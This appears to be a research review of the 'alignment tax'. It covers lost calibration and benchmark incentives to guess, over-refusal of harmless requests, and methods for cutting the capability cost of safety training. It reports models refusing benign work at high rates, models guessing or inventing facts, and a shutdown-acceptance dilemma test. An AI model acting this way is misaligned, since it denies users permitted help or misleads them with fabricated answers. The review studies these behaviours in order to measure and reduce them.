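The spread of a model's probabilities for each next token remains a partly useful signal, because these probabilities can be spread out even when the model's final answers all agree. On the questions with a single group, this spread predicted errors with an AUC of 0.60, only slightly better than chance. It worked better on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, where the AUC was 0.72. Letting a model answer only the half of those problems it was surest about raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%.

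### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

Two models can have the same accuracy but very different calibration. Suppose both get 70 questions right out of 100, but one is 70% confident in every answer and the other is 99% confident. They would get the same benchmark score, but someone relying on the second model would have far less warning that 30% of its answers are wrong.

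Pre-training encourages calibration because it penalises a model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If there are two possible tokens and the likelier one comes next 70% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.76. Lowering that probability to 0.7 cuts the penalty to 0.61, the minimum, so training pushes the model towards the true frequency.

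A reward for correct answers has the opposite effect. Suppose option B is right 70% of the time and the only other plausible option is right 30% of the time. A model that always picks B averages 0.70 points, while one that picks each option as often as it is right averages 0.58. The best strategy is to give B a probability of 1, which no longer shows how likely B is to be correct.

Accuracy tests can miss a loss of calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4 as an example. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was right. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less closely, although GPT-4's average exam score had hardly changed.

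The loss may be limited to the probabilities. Liu cites earlier research in which instruction tuning improved the confidence expressed in words in a model's output.

### How tests reward guessing

On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. The exam boards' deduction of 1/3 of a point for each wrong answer removes that advantage. But a model that can rule out one option still gains 1/9 of a point on average by guessing among the other three (1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9).

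Kalai and colleagues generalise this rule. If a model should answer only when it is more than a fraction *t* sure, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The cost is 1/3 of a point for *t* = 0.25, 1 point for *t* = 0.5 and 9 points for *t* = 0.9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) They want tests to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

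Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring helps to explain why models still hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. (Comparing repeated answers would have caught this particular mistake.)

Their explanation has two parts. Pre-training leaves a model with gaps, especially for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead, but developers also want good benchmark scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits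 when it is unsure.

The incentive is real, but the argument doesn't show how much guessing it causes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where models were rewarded for answering "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So the reward can change how often a model guesses, at least in mathematics.

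### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) built a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions that penalises wrong answers. The firm accepts that a guess can be worth making in some tasks, such as programming, but argues that models should never make up facts.

Besides accuracy, the firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is really a guess rate:

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

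It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the figures in the first two columns, from which the third follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tie on accuracy, but GPT-5 gives ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku is much less accurate than either, but it gives wrong answers less often.

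Newer models differ just as much. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guess rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate. In November the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. It had removed saturated questions from the benchmark in October, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model is more prone to guess.

Artificial Analysis' revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists guess rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It also ranks models by net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and its guess rate implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon would be safer for someone who can't check every answer, though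 someone who can might prefer Fable 5.1.

These figures don't show what caused the guessing, because they compare finished models from different companies rather than one model before and after alignment training. Those models differ in far more than their rewards. The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, even if the evidence available to the model supported it. The rate has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that never answered would have a guess rate of zero.

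### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers measure unnecessary refusals by giving a model harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and counting how many it refuses. Ordinary accuracy tests contain few such requests, and multiple-choice tests can miss refusals even when they cover sensitive subjects.

Refusals of harmless prompts have almost disappeared on the older tests but remain common on a harder one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports tests of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run in August 2026 with prompts from ten public collections. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts on XSTest, and between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject, a harder collection.

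XSTest is therefore close to saturated, and a low score on it is weak evidence that a model rarely refuses harmless requests. Some of the gap between the two tests may come from disagreement about which requests are harmless, because a prompt written to look dangerous can be a borderline case.

Specialists can face much higher refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models biology research prompts at three levels of risk. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models, including DeepSeek V3.2, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. These totals include requests that could help someone do harm, so they don't measure unnecessary refusals, and a very low rate may be a safety problem. The benign prompts, which the researchers wrote to be legitimate, are a better guide, and three models refused more than half of them.

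GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. If its refusals followed risk, the borderline rate should be higher.

The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Across all models and risk levels, *RefusalBench* found a rate of 30.2% when it counted only direct and indirect refusals, and 47.3% when it also counted partial answers and failed responses. Partial answers matter because a biologist who gets half a protocol still can't do the experiment, though they may not call that a refusal.

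Some refusals come from separate classifiers rather than the model. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model has one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusals among recent models. But Jordan found that classifiers had blocked most of the requests Opus 5 did not answer on OR-Bench-Hard, another collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers are more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5.

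*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis found Claude Fable 5 handed over to an older model on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Fewer unneeded refusals are an improvement only if the model still refuses harmful requests, so tests should measure both. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

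## Can the cost be reduced or avoided?

Researchers have reduced the measured drop in test scores from safety and preference training by averaging weights, adjusting gradients, changing the training data or adding alignment material earlier in training. In one case, the drop shrank by more than three-quarters. No method has yet prevented losses on every test, and nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

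A method can also appear to avoid the alignment tax because it has no effect. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) applied an earlier method called NSPO, which is meant to protect general ability, to Qwen2.5-7B. The average score on five general tests barely changed (68.90 to 68.86), but the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer barely changed either (4.59% to 4.68%). On Qwen3-4B, the same method more than halved harmful answers, from 2.87% to 1.18%, and lowered general ability by 0.3 points. A claim of "no tax" is therefore only interesting if the model became safer and the tests could have revealed a loss. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

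### Averaging the weights from before and after

The simplest remedy needs no further training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, averaged a model's weights from before and after RLHF:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_before + λθ_after

If RLHF moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, λ = 0.2 sets it to 0.52. Setting λ to 0 restores the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully tuned one.

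Most of the experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, which Lin and colleagues had already tuned to follow instructions. As RLHF went on, the reward rose while translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Lowering λ recovered ability but reduced the reward. For a given reward, averaging preserved more ability than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. Mixing in pre-training text, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, beat averaging only on reading comprehension.

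Lin and colleagues recommend λ = 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment. This is hard to reconcile with the trade-off they describe, because under their formula this value keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made.

Lin and colleagues also tried a different λ for each third of the network, chosen to keep the reward high. In Zephyr-7B-β, this raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's replies from 8.1% to 9.3%, and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are relative to the tuned model, so they don't show how much of the original loss remained. They acknowledge that the tax has "not been fully eliminated".

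Their tests detected an alignment tax. Four of the seven tests were multiple-choice, but the other three required the model to produce an answer or a translation. However, the models are now old and had only 3 or 7 billion parameters.

### Removing the part of an update that does harm

Averaging shrinks the whole change, including the part that makes the model safer. Orthogonal projection tries to remove only the part that harms general ability. Sun and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this in four steps:

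1. Take a few hundred general examples, some about helpfulness and some about truthfulness, and calculate how the weights would have to change to improve on each kind.
2. Turn these changes into a set of perpendicular directions.
3. Remove from each safety update whatever lies along those directions, and apply the rest.
4. Recalculate the directions every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

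Imagine a model with just two weights, whose general ability improves fastest in the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8). A safety update *s* = (2, −4) has a component of 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2 along *u*, so it would reduce ability. Projection subtracts that component:

*s* − (*s*·*u*)*u* = (2, −4) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The new update is at right angles to *u*, since 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. Its length is 4.0, compared with 4.5 for the original, so most of the safety update survives. (Young's geometric theory gives the same fraction, 89%.)

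The protection is exact only for infinitely small steps, and only for the abilities in the reference examples. When Sun and colleagues used only helpfulness examples, this did little to protect the model's factual accuracy.

They compared projection with three other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on safety data. The other three were averaging, mixing in general data, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. StrongReject is a set of harmful requests, AdvGLUE tests language tasks with misleading changes to the text, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions. Higher is better throughout:

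| | Before | Safety training | With averaging | With LoRA | With general data mixed in | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.4 | 100.0 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 29.4 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 64.8 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
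| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

LoRA reached the highest safety score but increased every loss in the table. Averaging recovered about two-thirds of the loss in instruction following but lost 44% of the safety gain on StrongReject. Projection recovered nearly all of the instruction-following loss and kept the safety gain. But it recovered only about half of the loss on AdvGLUE, and the MMLU score fell further than it did with plain safety training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the IFEval score dropped from 67.3 to 43.3 after safety training, and projection raised it only to 57.7.

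The paper's headline figure makes projection look better than these scores do. It averages the percentage change on all ten tests, and projection raises that average from 34.0% to 42.7%. SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points, because a rise from 0.5 to 3.0 is very large in relative terms. The original model got only 3.3% right on SimpleQA, so this gain is a poor basis for judging the method.

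GPQA couldn't have revealed much either, because the original model scored only 34.2% on its four-option questions, or about 12% after correction for guessing. IFEval is the most informative of these tests, because it requires written answers and the score had plenty of room to fall. The main comparison includes no mathematics or programming.

Projection increased the time for supervised safety training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with general data mixed in took just over four hours. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

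### Safety examples in the model's own words

The DirectRefusal experiments showed how much damage 1,000 short refusals can do to a reasoning model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the problem was the unfamiliar style of the examples. Before training the model, they had it rewrite the reasoning and reply in each example in its own words. They kept the original if the rewrite was too long or if the model commented on the task instead of doing it.

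They tested this on s1.1-7B with three safety datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. Afterwards:

| Dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
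| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting cut the loss from DirectRefusal from 39.3 points to 9.1 and reduced safety only slightly. It helped much less with STAR-1, where the model still lost 13.7 points. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the loss from DirectRefusal fell from 21.4 points to 8.3.

These tests could reveal a tax, because two of the four are mathematics tests with written answers and no score started above 82%. Some of the loss may be due to format. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score about 10%, the model scored 4.3% after training on the original R1-ACT examples. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give readable answers or reaching the limit of 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together.

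Xie and colleagues also varied how many of the 600 examples were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. This is good evidence that rewriting prevents much of the damage, but not that familiar style is the reason. DirectRefusal's reasoning is very short, so rewriting may have helped simply by making it longer.

The study's best result came from QLoRA, a low-memory version of LoRA. With rewritten examples, safe answers rose to 98.7% and reasoning rose slightly to 59.2%. With the original examples, QLoRA neither lowered reasoning nor made answers safer, and five of the eight individual scores were identical to the untrained model's. Such a large difference between two versions of the same data is odd, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

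Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that even examples in the model's own words cause some of the tax if the model wrote them before training began. In their method, the model writes new replies throughout training. For each token, it learns to match the probabilities given by a frozen copy of itself that has an extra instruction to be safe. The two copies differ most in the first ten tokens of a reply, which determine whether the model complies, so training has the most effect there. This method balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed replies did. The improvement was largest in small models, with a gain of 8.85 points at 1.5 billion parameters. The largest models tested had 8 billion.

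SafeSteer narrows the training further, to 50 tokens associated with refusal. Li and colleagues trained on 100 harmful prompts and no general data. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and average ability rose by 0.3 points. In Llama 3 8B, harmful answers fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. All four models in the study had already been safety-tuned and gave harmful answers to fewer than 6% of the prompts before this training, so this is an easier problem than making s1.1-7B safe.

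Four of SafeSteer's five general tests require written answers, but one of them, AlpacaEval, is nearly saturated. It measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of Alpaca-7B, an old and weak model. Qwen's win rate fell from 96.0% to 94.0%, so the share of comparisons it failed to win rose by about half, from 4% to 6%.

### Rewards for safe reasoning

SAVeR² relies mainly on reinforcement learning instead of fixed examples. Sun and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the four-step projection method) first fine-tune the model on 100 examples of reasoning about safety. They then reward it for recognising the danger in a request, avoiding harmful content, reaching an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering useful alternatives.

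GPT-4o assigns these rewards, although the paper calls them "verifiable", and it agreed with human markers 90–94% of the time. A program can directly check only the rewards for mathematics and code problems, which the researchers mix into the same training to preserve those abilities.

SAVeR² also projects the safety update, but only when the update conflicts with reasoning. In the two-weight example, an update of (2, 1) would improve general ability, so SAVeR² would leave it unchanged. The earlier method would cut it to (0.8, −0.6), which removes the improvement as well as the risk of harm.

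Safety scores rose from an average of 44.0 to 92.8 in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 65.8 to 94.3 in a 14-billion one. General ability changed like this:

| | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.8% | 33.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.2% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
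| MMLU | 48.6% | 50.4% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| **Average** | 65.5% | 64.8% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The averages support the claim that the tax is small, but not that it has been eliminated. The 7B model solved ten fewer of the 166 problems on LiveCodeBench, the programming test with the most room to show a loss. The 14B model's average rose only because it solved one more of the 30 AIME problems. Its 3.1-point drop on MMLU is harder to attribute to chance because MMLU has far more questions. Scores on MATH-500 and HumanEval were too close to the maximum to be very informative.

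GDPval and ProfBench, two tests of professional work graded against detailed criteria, provide better evidence. The 7B model's score fell only from 49.8 to 49.6 on GDPval and from 16.0 to 15.7 on ProfBench.

Projection itself may account for little of the benefit. Without it, the 7B model scored only 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and solved only two fewer LiveCodeBench problems.

The clearest downside was an increase in refusals of harmless requests. The original 7B model refused 4.7% of them, and the version whose safety scores match the main results refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests cut that to 22.3% but slightly weakened safety. The increase in refusals would not have shown up in any of the five accuracy tests.

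SAVeR² is also the only method here that researchers tried on a very large model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using 1,024 AI accelerators. The only general test they report for that model is MMLU, where its score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with scores already near the ceiling, so this result can't establish that the model kept its ability to reason at length or write programs.

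### Alignment material in pre-training

Developers could also start alignment during pretraining, so that later safety training has less to change. *Alignment Pretraining* describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on data that included about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text about AI systems behaving well, roughly 1% of the total. The researchers then gave the models two-option questions about dilemmas, such as whether to accept being shut down. Before post-training, the model trained with the extra text chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without it. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9% and 34%.

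The paper calls the safety tax "minimal", because average scores on seven general tests fell by only 2–4 points. Some individual tests fell much further. These are results after post-training, with the synthetic text added either throughout or only in a short final stage of base-model training:

| | No added text | Added throughout | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53% | 51% | 47% |
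| ARC-Easy | 85% | 74% | 83% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66% | 55% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 35% | 30% | 36% |
| IFEval | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33% | 31% | 32% |

On PIQA, which has two options per question, the score corrected for guessing fell from 32% to 10% for the model with added text throughout, a loss of over two-thirds of its measured ability. Three of the seven tests are multiple-choice, and most of the damage appears on those three. Only ARC-Easy scores were anywhere near the maximum, and PopQA was so hard for these models that their scores had little room to fall.

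Adding the text at the end of training avoided most of the losses on ARC-Easy and PIQA, but MMLU fell by six points. The method required only a billion extra training tokens, half of them synthetic. It also kept most of the benefit. Without a special prompt, the post-trained model that got the text at the end chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had the text throughout.

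Pre-training each model took about 20,000 hours of GPU time, so the researchers trained only one of each kind. Some of the differences may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs. Repeating just the short final stage several times would take much less compute and would test whether the drop on MMLU is real.
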